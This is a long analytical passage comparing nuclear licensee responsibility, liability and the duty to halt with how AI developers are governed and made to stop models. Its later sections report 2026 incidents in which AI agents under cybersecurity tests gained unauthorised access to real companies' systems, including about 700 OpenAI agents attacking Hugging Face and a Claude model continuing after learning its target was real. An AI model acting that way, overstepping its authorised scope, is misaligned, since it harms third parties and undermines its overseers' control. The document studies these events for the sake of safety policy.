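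Channelling may make suppliers less careful. *Shared Liability* (Rathore, 2026) argues that India's earlier rules gave suppliers an important incentive to improve safety, because they knew they might have to pay. Without such rules, the operator can still ask for a right of recourse in its contract, but a supplier with few competitors can refuse. Suppliers still have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the safety duties that a regulator can enforce.

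India tried the alternative in 2010. Many Indians remembered the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people. India's new nuclear liability act still made the operator pay victims, but section 17(b) let it recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for this. Section 46 also preserved claims against the operator under other laws.

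Suppliers objected that the risk was out of proportion to their sales. Power Line's *Nuclear Power Reforms* (2026) gives the example of a supplier that sells equipment worth Rs 100 million and faces a claim for far more. The operator's liability was capped at Rs 15 billion, 150 times that sale. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, suppliers' open-ended exposure was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India. American and French companies had expected to sell reactors there after the 2008 nuclear agreement between India and the United States, but the sales stalled. Russia, whose reactor builder is state-owned, kept building at Kudankulam, so this exposure did not deter every foreign supplier.

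In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 act with the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, and PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025* describe the main changes to liability:

| | 2010 act | 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's maximum liability for a power reactor | Rs 15 billion | Rs 1 billion to Rs 30 billion, depending on size |
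| Recourse against a supplier for defects | Automatic | Only if the contract provides it |
| Claims against the operator under other laws | Possible | No longer possible |

According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the government still pays the difference between the operator's limit and an overall limit of 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's accounting unit. The overall limit is roughly $400 million. Sharma points out that the clean-up after Fukushima has cost billions of dollars, so the limits would probably be far too low for a serious accident.

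Lawyers quoted in Business Today's *Opening the reactor gates* believe that the new act also ends the operator's strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Sharma mentions no such change and finds most of the other liability provisions similar to those of 2010. The act takes effect only on dates the government announces (Chambers and Partners, *Nuclear Energy Act*). The government published draft rules on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 4 September (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*). The rules would require operators to hold insurance or other financial security (Jacob, 2026, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards*).

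India's experience shows that liability can affect whether a supplier sells at all. It is weak evidence on whether liability makes suppliers more careful, because the companies that stayed away built nothing in India to compare. Recourse may also discourage suppliers from reporting defects after a sale, since a warning to customers that a batch of pumps may fail could become evidence against the supplier. Channelling liability to the operator removes that reason to keep quiet, but it also removes a reason to test the pumps properly before selling them.

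### What a limit does to the decision to stop

Suppose a reactor has a 1% chance of an accident that would cause $100 billion of harm to the public. The law limits the operator's liability to $1 billion, and halting the reactor would remove the danger but cost $50 million.

The expected loss to the public is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is 20 times the $50 million cost of halting. But the operator's expected liability is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is only a fifth of that cost. If the operator considers only its liability, it will keep the reactor running.

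An accident would probably destroy the reactor as well. If the plant is worth $8 billion to the operator, an accident would cost it $9 billion in all, and its expected loss rises to $90 million, which gives it a reason to halt. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 suggests that losing the reactor can matter much more than liability. According to the NRC, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs for that accident, whereas cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion.

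Halting is worthwhile for the operator if the chance of an accident is greater than

cost of halting ÷ loss from an accident.

| Losses the operator considers | Size of loss | It halts if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Its limited liability | $1 billion | 5% |
| Its limited liability and its plant | $9 billion | 0.56% |
| All harm to the public and its plant | $108 billion | 0.046% |

The plant's value therefore makes the operator much more cautious, but not cautious enough. If the chance of an accident is between 0.046% and 0.56%, the operator keeps running a reactor it should stop.

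The incentive also weakens as the plant ages. If a reactor near the end of its life is worth $2 billion, the operator halts only if the chance of an accident exceeds about 1.7%. Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If an insurer pays the $1 billion liability, and the premium doesn't depend on what the operator does this week, the liability doesn't affect this week's decision. American licensees must also hold at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating their own sites, which reduces what an accident would cost them.

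Abolishing the limit would help only partly, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the operator's main asset is the reactor, an accident destroys most of what victims could claim. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

If the risk estimate had been right, even unlimited liability would not have given FirstEnergy a reason to inspect Davis-Besse on time. Waiting saved about $6 million and carried an estimated 5-in-a-million chance of core damage, so the delay would have lost money on average only if an accident cost more than $1.2 trillion ($6 million ÷ 0.000005). But the estimate left out the corrosion. Liability makes managers account for the dangers they believe in, and FirstEnergy's managers did not believe that corrosion endangered the plant.

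Strict liability gives a company more reason to look for dangers than a fault-based rule does. A company that pays only when a court finds it careless may prefer not to look, because nobody can then prove that it knew of the danger. Under strict liability, it pays for an accident whether or not it knew.

### Does liability change what companies do?

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to test statistically whether liability makes operators stop sooner, and countries with different liability laws also have different regulators and reactors. Japan's experience is a reason not to expect too much from liability. Its law set no limit on TEPCO's liability, yet the company kept running Fukushima Daiichi despite its own tsunami estimate. Worry about lawsuits even gave the company a reason not to admit that the plant had a problem.

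Better evidence comes from other industries. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines what happened when Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds, which guarantee money to repair environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small companies that were more likely to have poor environmental records, and pollution problems fell sharply. This suggests that liability can make an industry safer when the money is guaranteed in advance and a company cannot avoid paying by going bankrupt.

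The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), by Michelle Mello and colleagues, reviewed research on malpractice lawsuits. Most of the studies found no significant link between a greater risk of liability and better care. This may be partly because doctors usually carry insurance that pays the damages.

A nuclear operator, like an oil well operator, can go bankrupt before paying for the damage it causes. But insurers can use claims from thousands of wells to set a price, and they have far fewer claims from reactors. The Texan result is therefore a reason to require financial security from nuclear operators, but only weak evidence that the requirement would make them stop sooner.

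### Strict liability and insurance for AI developers

A reactor accident destroys the reactor, and in the example above the risk of losing the plant gave the operator most of its incentive to halt. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because it still has the model and the data centres after its model helps someone cause a disaster. It may lose customers or face new regulation, but it can hope to blame the user or the company that deployed the model. Liability would therefore have to provide more of the incentive than it does for a reactor operator.

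In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a scheme close to the nuclear model. He would make developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. He would also require developers to buy insurance, and he expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation.

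The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is more concerned with harms that no court could make a developer pay for. He also favours strict liability and compulsory insurance, but would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also draws on nuclear power, but relies more on the duty of care, the ordinary legal duty to take reasonable precautions. American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached this duty by not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. The same reasoning could give voluntary AI safety standards legal force. The paper proposes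 that developers document how they manage risks, with certification by a federal body, and suggests a Price-Anderson-style limit on liability could encourage them to take part.

Limiting a developer's liability in exchange for certification would be risky, because the limit makes the developer less willing to halt. Certification would have to improve safety by more than this weaker incentive reduced it, and a developer could qualify for the limit with good paperwork alone.

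### Can anyone insure it?

Private insurers offer at most $500 million of liability cover for an American nuclear site, after almost 70 years of insuring reactors. They have much less experience with advanced AI, and the risk may be harder to spread across policies because a fault in a popular model could affect all of its users on the same day, whereas a reactor accident happens at one site.

A small policy would also give the insurer little reason to watch for catastrophes. An insurer that covers $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has the same problem as an operator with limited liability. It may still insist on precautions against smaller accidents, and some of those precautions would also help prevent larger ones.

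### Who caused the harm?

Under channelling, nobody has to find out who was careless, but victims still have to show which installation harmed them. That is usually straightforward after a large release of radiation. If a criminal uses three companies' models and some software of his own to plan an attack, it may be impossible to tell which model enabled the attack, or whether he would have succeeded without any of them.

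Strict liability does not solve this problem, and channelling solves it only once someone has identified the model. The nuclear rule on theft would at least settle one hard case, by making a developer pay for harm that thieves did with its stolen weights. Kierans and colleagues describe nuclear operators as liable for harm by third parties when their security was inadequate, and think AI companies should likewise answer for misuse of their systems. The Paris Convention goes further and normally makes the operator pay for harm done with stolen material, however good its security was.

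### When the harm is too large to pay for

Weil proposes punitive damages for companies that could not pay for the worst accident they might cause. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. The public would bear the other $950 billion, which at a 0.1% chance is an expected loss of $950 million. Suppose the same fault also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident instead. If a court added punitive damages of $19 billion for the minor accident ($950 million ÷ 0.05), the developer's expected loss would match the expected harm.

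The method depends on minor accidents being likely enough and happening before a catastrophe. If the chance of the minor accident were only 1%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer could pay. If the first accident were the catastrophe, the court would have had no earlier case in which to award damages. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the developer would no doubt dispute the estimate.

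*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. The government would insure them against losses that private insurers will not cover, and set each developer's fee according to its risk. A developer that made its model safer would pay less. In one example, the fee would be $950 million. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risks under a scheme that rewards honest answers.

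This is the more promising idea, because it works even if no minor accident ever happens. But if the experts put the risk ten times too low, the fee will be ten times too low as well. The fee also has to change quickly to affect a decision to halt, because a developer that has already paid for the year saves nothing by switching off a model when it discovers a dangerous fault.

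## Which organisation would count as the licensee of an AI system?

An insurance fee or a duty to halt has to apply to a particular organisation. For a reactor, this is the organisation that holds the licence. AI developers generally don't need a comparable licence to train or sell a model, so a rule for AI would have to identify the responsible organisation in some other way.

Nuclear law gives the licensee prime responsibility because its staff know the plant's hazards, control its operation and can shut it down. The natural equivalent in AI would be a company that meets all three conditions for an AI system. The candidates are the developer, the deployer, the compute host and the modifier (a firm that changes someone else's model, usually by training it further on its own data). How people access the model determines which of them has the necessary knowledge and control.

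| Arrangement | Who knows the hazard best | Who controls operation | Who can stop all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer uses the model internally | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| The developer serves the model to customers | Developer for the model, deployer for its own product | Developer, and deployer within its product | Developer |
| Another company's cloud serves the model | Developer for the model, host for unusual use | Host | Host, and the developer if it has kept that power |
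| Anyone can download the weights | Developer at first, later perhaps a modifier | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody |

### When the developer runs the model

A developer that uses a model internally, for instance to write its own software, easily passes the test. Its staff trained the model, decide what it works on and can switch it off. If the developer rents the data centre, the host can also cut off the machines but knows little about what the model is doing on them.

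Internal use has a different weakness. It is obvious who should halt the model, but there is no backup if they fail to, because people outside the company may not know that the model exists. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with less and less human oversight, where regulators cannot see them. A reactor is harder to overlook, because inspectors know where it is and the grid operator notices when it stops.

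When the developer serves the model to other companies, it can still withdraw the model from one customer or all of them, but it may not know what a customer has connected the model to. Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to pay invoices, and it starts paying the wrong people. The developer sees only text going in and out. The firm knows money is leaving its account, and it can disconnect the model from the bank within minutes without affecting anyone else.

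If the firm caused the problem by giving the model too much access, disconnecting the model is enough. If the model misreads a common type of invoice, other customers have the same problem, and only the developer can stop the model for all of them. One could therefore treat the firm's payment system and the model as two facilities, with the firm as the licensee responsible for the first and the developer as the licensee responsible for the second.

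This division is sensible, but it brings back the waiting problem whenever the cause is unclear, because the firm can blame the model and the developer can blame the product. A nuclear licensee that suspects a pump is faulty does not wait for the manufacturer to admit it. Likewise, the firm should disconnect the model first and then tell the developer, which has to decide what to do about its other customers. Only the developer can notice the same fault at 50 different customers.

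### When another company's cloud runs it

Some developers let a cloud company run their models and sell access to them. The cloud company has the weights on its machines, deals with the customers and can shut down the service. The developer knows the model better, but may not see how those customers use it.

The case for making the host the licensee is that it has physical control and that a regulator could more easily supervise a few large hosts than hundreds of developers. But a host may run dozens of models that it did not train, and it often promises customers not to read their data. It can detect a customer's unusual use of computing power more easily than it can tell what the model is doing. Some large hosts also own shares in the developers whose models they run, which gives them another reason to keep the service on.

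The developer is probably the better choice, provided it keeps the power to stop the model. It would need a contractual right and the technical means to stop every hosted copy without the host's agreement. A developer that gave up this power by contract could not use the contract as an excuse, any more than a nuclear licensee could. The host would still have its own duty to act on what it can see, such as a customer plainly using the model to commit crimes.

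### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. A developer that does this loses the control that made it the obvious licensee, because it cannot delete copies from other people's computers or make anyone install a safer version. Each person who runs a copy controls only that copy, so nobody can stop the model everywhere. The nuclear principle therefore no longer fits, because it assumes that the responsible organisation can shut down what it is responsible for.

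Suppose the developer discovers a dangerous fault and warns everyone who runs a copy, and each of them independently has a 99% chance of stopping. The chance that all of them stop is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, with ten copies, about 37% with 100, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Stopping 99% of the copies prevents roughly 99% of the damage if the model gives bad medical advice, but it may prevent very little if a single copy is enough to help someone plan an attack.

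The nearest nuclear equivalent to copied model weights is a lost or stolen radiation source. A government can search for that single object with detectors, but weights emit nothing a detector could find, and anyone who has them can make more copies. The source's radioactivity also fades, whereas outdated weights become less dangerous only if newer systems can defend against them.

### Does the duty fall on the release?

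A defender of the nuclear model could apply the duty to the decision to publish the weights. At that point the developer still has them, knows more about them than anyone else and can prevent their release by doing nothing. This resembles the approval a reactor needs before commissioning.

But a reactor's operator can correct a mistake after start-up, whereas a developer cannot take back published weights. The decision to publish therefore has to account for dangers that people discover only later, including any that modifiers create, and a model that is safe enough to serve may not be safe enough to publish. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will discover a serious fault, and that the fault would cause $10 billion of harm a year for as long as people use the model. If the developer serves the model itself and halts it within a week, the expected harm is about $4 million. If people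 keep using downloaded copies for three years, it is $600 million.

The same reasoning suggests that testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded. However, the Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary testing regime would not cover these models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*, which draws on Reuters.

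There are good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model closely, and a hospital with its own copy can keep using it when the developer halts its service. Releasing a model also adds little danger if it can do little that older published models cannot. A strict release test would have to weigh these benefits, because a developer can always pass it by publishing nothing.

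### Or does it pass to whoever runs the copy?

The prime responsibility principle can also apply to each copy of a model separately, since it covers whoever is in charge, with or without a licence. A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers is in charge of that copy, because it decides what the copy does and can switch it off. The bank would therefore have prime responsibility for it.

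Placing the duty on whoever runs the model works well for banks and hospitals, which are easy to find, have lawyers and have something to lose by breaking the rules. It works less well for a hobbyist who has never read the safety documents, and hardly at all for a criminal who downloaded the model because nobody else could switch it off. The criminal would still have the duty in law, but a regulator could not enforce it without first finding him.

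The two replies are compatible. The developer could be responsible for the release and keep a supplier's duty to warn people about faults, while each user was responsible for running their own copy. Compute hosts would matter more here than in any other arrangement, because a large model needs more hardware than most people own. A host could stop the copies on its own machines once someone warned it of the danger. But a smaller model may run on a laptop. Even if everyone did their duty, no organisation would have both the duty and the power to stop every copy.

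### How EU law treats a change of hands

The EU's AI Act already has rules on who is responsible when a model passes from one company to another. It places the main duties for a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, on its "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explains how it applies this definition. A company that pays another firm to develop a model and then markets the model is the provider, just as a nuclear operator remains the licensee when it hires a contractor. A developer that uploads a model to someone else's website also remains the provider. Offering a model through a cloud service counts as putting it on the market.

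The provider may still know less about the model than the contractor that trained it. Nuclear operators have a similar problem and appoint a design authority to deal with it. The gap in knowledge can be wider when a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The European Commission then treats the second company as the provider, although that company may not control the weights.

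A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is, roughly, the potential of the most advanced models to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model has such advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's rough test of significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

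| Original training | Threshold if the modifier knows the figure | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ operations, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In all three examples, a modifier faces a lower threshold if it does not know the original figure, so it has a reason to find out.

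The threshold is easy to apply but measures the size of a change instead of its danger. A firm could weaken a model's safety training with far less than a third of the original computing power. The European Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could presumably still treat such a firm as the provider. It accepts that few modifications now reach the threshold but expects more to do so as modifiers use more computing power. Its *General FAQ* is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed a third.

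The three-feature test would give a different answer for downloaded weights, because someone who modifies and runs a copy is in charge of it, however little computing power the change took. The European Commission comes closer to this view in a footnote, where it considers who controls the weights when deciding whether the original provider or a customer has modified a model. A customer that trains a model further through the developer's online service may never receive the weights, and the developer can still switch off the resulting model.

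When a modifier does become a provider, both it and the original provider may have to comply with the rules, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For most models, the modifier only has to document and account for its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks.

Publishing the weights does not end a provider's duties either. Some open-source models are exempt from documentation rules, but those with systemic risk are not. Their providers must keep reducing the risks for as long as people use the models. A provider can study the risk from copies on other people's computers but has few ways to reduce it.

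The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties with fines.

### Who is responsible inside the company?

Naming the developer as licensee leaves open who within the company has to act. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, divides responsibility for systemic risks within the company. A board committee oversees how those risks are managed. Executives, such as the heads of research or product, are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and may not also run research or product development. Auditors check whether the risk management works. The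 company has to give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The separate risk executive resembles the safety oversight unit that INSAG wants outside a plant's chain of command. But this part of the code creates no equivalent of the reactor operator, who has the authority to shut down the plant immediately. A company could fill every post and still have nobody on duty at night who is allowed to stop a training run without a vice-president's approval.

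### When an outside evaluator runs the test

Developers hire outside firms to test whether new models can break into computer systems, often with safeguards switched off so that the testers can measure what the model can do. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during such tests. Each had to explain how far it was responsible for a test that another firm had helped to run.

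Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, gives the fullest account. Three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, an evaluation firm. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

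Anthropic began reviewing its tests after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, the first day of the review, Anthropic found signs of a problem and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice them, though it then stopped within a day. Nuclear repair deadlines likewise do not limit how long a fault can go unnoticed.

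Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and wrote that both companies could have checked the environment and the records more thoroughly. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The review deliberately avoided blame, and this promise about repairs does not admit legal liability.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two faults in behaviour, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company conceded that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards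 to commit to specific practices, such as verifying the environment before each evaluation and monitoring it in real time. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents.

Meta was quicker to name its contractor. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". Irregular, which had alerted Meta to the breach, called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and said it was preparing a paper on safer testing. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts.

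Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident with the same evaluator the day before. Three competing developers had therefore relied on one contractor and had the same kind of accident, a common-mode failure. Other clients may also have been affected, but Irregular declined to say because its investigation was continuing, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

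### Does hiring an evaluator transfer the duty?

Under the no-delegation rule, Meta could still have prime responsibility even if its statement about the cause is entirely correct. Meta chose to test the model and chose the contractor, and a nuclear licensee in its position would have had to supervise the contractor's work. Anthropic's promise to fix the problem as if it alone were responsible is closer to the nuclear principle, although nuclear law would not make the licensee solely responsible. Irregular had its own duty to provide the environment its clients believed they were using.

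The developer can also normally stop such a test. Anthropic's new practices let the test environment connect only to the interface that outsiders use to access the model, which implies that the model runs elsewhere, under the control of Anthropic or its host. Anthropic could then end a test by refusing further requests, if someone was watching. One of the three Claude models stopped on its own once it had evidence that its target was real, but another carried on, so a developer cannot rely on the model to stop itself.

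A developer that approves every detail of a test may steer the evaluator away from embarrassing results. To avoid this, the two could divide their roles as in nuclear safety. The developer can insist on a sealed environment, a working alarm and the power to stop the test, while the evaluator decides what to test and what to report.

The licensee is harder to identify when the evaluator is not a contractor. Anthropic reports that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. That decision put it in the position of an operator, so by the IAEA's logic it had a duty to keep the activity safe. Anthropic still had a duty for the model, which it had supplied with reduced safeguards. A regulator that runs dangerous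 tests itself also has to judge its own work, which is a reason to have another body review the tests.

Whoever is responsible also has to warn the victims, because the victims may be the only ones who can check what someone took or changed. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and for this reason the delay is a problem whatever caused the breach. The people in charge of a portal cannot change passwords or warn patients until they hear of a breach. A nuclear licensee that exceeds a safety limit has to notify the regulator before its investigation is complete, though an AI developer may want to finish its own first.

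### When a nuclear plant uses AI

Nuclear regulators already have an identified licensee, but that licensee may want to use AI that somebody else developed. The Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out principles to consider in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

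The regulators write that licensees must show that they adequately control the risks of nuclear activities, and they make no exception for AI. In one of their examples, an AI system analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may trip the reactor too, which puts unnecessary strain on the safety systems. The regulators expect the nuclear operator to manage this risk.

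They never state outright that the licensee keeps prime responsibility for a machine's decisions. They write that, with a machine decision-maker, the human "may or may not be responsible for the behaviour of the machine". The sentence probably refers to individuals, such as a reactor operator whose personal licence assumes that he makes the decisions himself. It would be unfair to punish him for an action he could neither foresee nor prevent. But the company chose to install the system, and under the IAEA's rule it cannot pass the responsibility to anyone else.

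A licensee would find it hard to meet this responsibility by relying on the supplier's assurances. According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so the licensee cannot enter a reliable figure in its risk model. They suggest surrounding the AI with simpler equipment that limits what it can do. If people would have no time to check the AI's output, the plant needs either an AI system that works properly or sturdier systems that can cope when it fails. The regulators think a licensee would struggle to justify using AI at all where a failure would be serious enough.

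A person in the control room is not always a sufficient backup. The regulators warn that operators may start to trust a system that usually works and stop checking it. They also want licensees to consider when and how to return control to the AI after a person takes over. Returning control is a small restart decision, and a licensee that followed the rule for reactor trips would first find out why the person had to step in.

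## Do AI developers already have a duty to halt, and have they halted?

For most AI systems, the developer is the closest equivalent to a nuclear licensee, but the law does not yet treat it as one. No rule in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to stop a model when a measurement passes a stated limit, the way a reactor's technical specifications require its licensee to shut it down. Developers have weaker obligations, some legal and some self-imposed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work because of safety concerns.

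### What the law requires

A rule can require the developer to stop, let an authority order the developer to stop, or only require the developer to publish or report something. A nuclear licensee is subject to all three kinds of rule.

| Rule | Duty to stop | Power to order a stop | Duty to publish or report | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not expressly | Yes, for models on the market | Yes | Binding |
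| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable | No | Yes | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework contains one | No | Yes | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | No | Yes | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | No | No | Outside audits | Voluntary |

The EU has the strongest of these laws. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. It does not mention stopping, but a provider would presumably have to stop if it had no other way to reduce a risk. The IAEA's principles imply a duty to shut down a reactor in much the same way, and neither text specifies when the duty applies.

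Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is close to an order. But the wording concerns models on the market, and most of what developers halted in 2026 was training and testing. To stop a training run, the Commission would probably have to use its separate power to request measures against a serious systemic risk.

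The Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks before continuing, and withdraw the model if necessary. This is a duty to halt, and it covers training. However, each company decides for itself what counts as acceptable. A nuclear licensee also drafts its own limits, but the regulator must approve them before the reactor starts. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the act.

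California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to "comply with" it. If the framework contains a promise to pause, breaking the promise can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law doesn't require such a promise, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

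OpenAI divides its promises between two documents. It introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). That framework allows the company's older Preparedness Framework to go beyond what the law requires. A promise to halt that appears only in the older document may therefore be harder to enforce under SB 53, although California could still argue that a false promise misled the public.

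SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into another company's computers without the incident meeting either definition.

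New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

The newest of the five is the accord President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

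### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for the models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

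Nuclear licensees have no such exception. FirstEnergy could not have justified running Davis-Besse by showing that a rival's reactor also had a corroded lid.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. At the High threshold, OpenAI may not deploy a model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

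No large developer has made a commitment closer to a reactor's safety limit than this one. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders who approve a restart are also responsible for the company's sales.

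OpenAI may also have changed who does the work behind these recommendations. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The halts of 2026

The two companies decided on all of the following halts themselves. Several affected reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

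| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What kept running | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Research runs with certain tools; reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Public services; research that OpenAI had cleared | Two weeks for the training, longer for some research |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Break-ins during its own tests | Cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training environments | Public services; other training | Several weeks |
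| OpenAI, from 7 August | Signs that its new model Astra might be Critical | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that did | Varied; some work was still on hold in September |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Public services | 11 days |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Its planned October release | The earlier GPT-6 Astra | Still held back in November |

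### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

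OpenAI therefore could have stopped its agents but did not know it needed to. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use and on the largest reinforcement learning runs, which OpenAI considered the most dangerous. It did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

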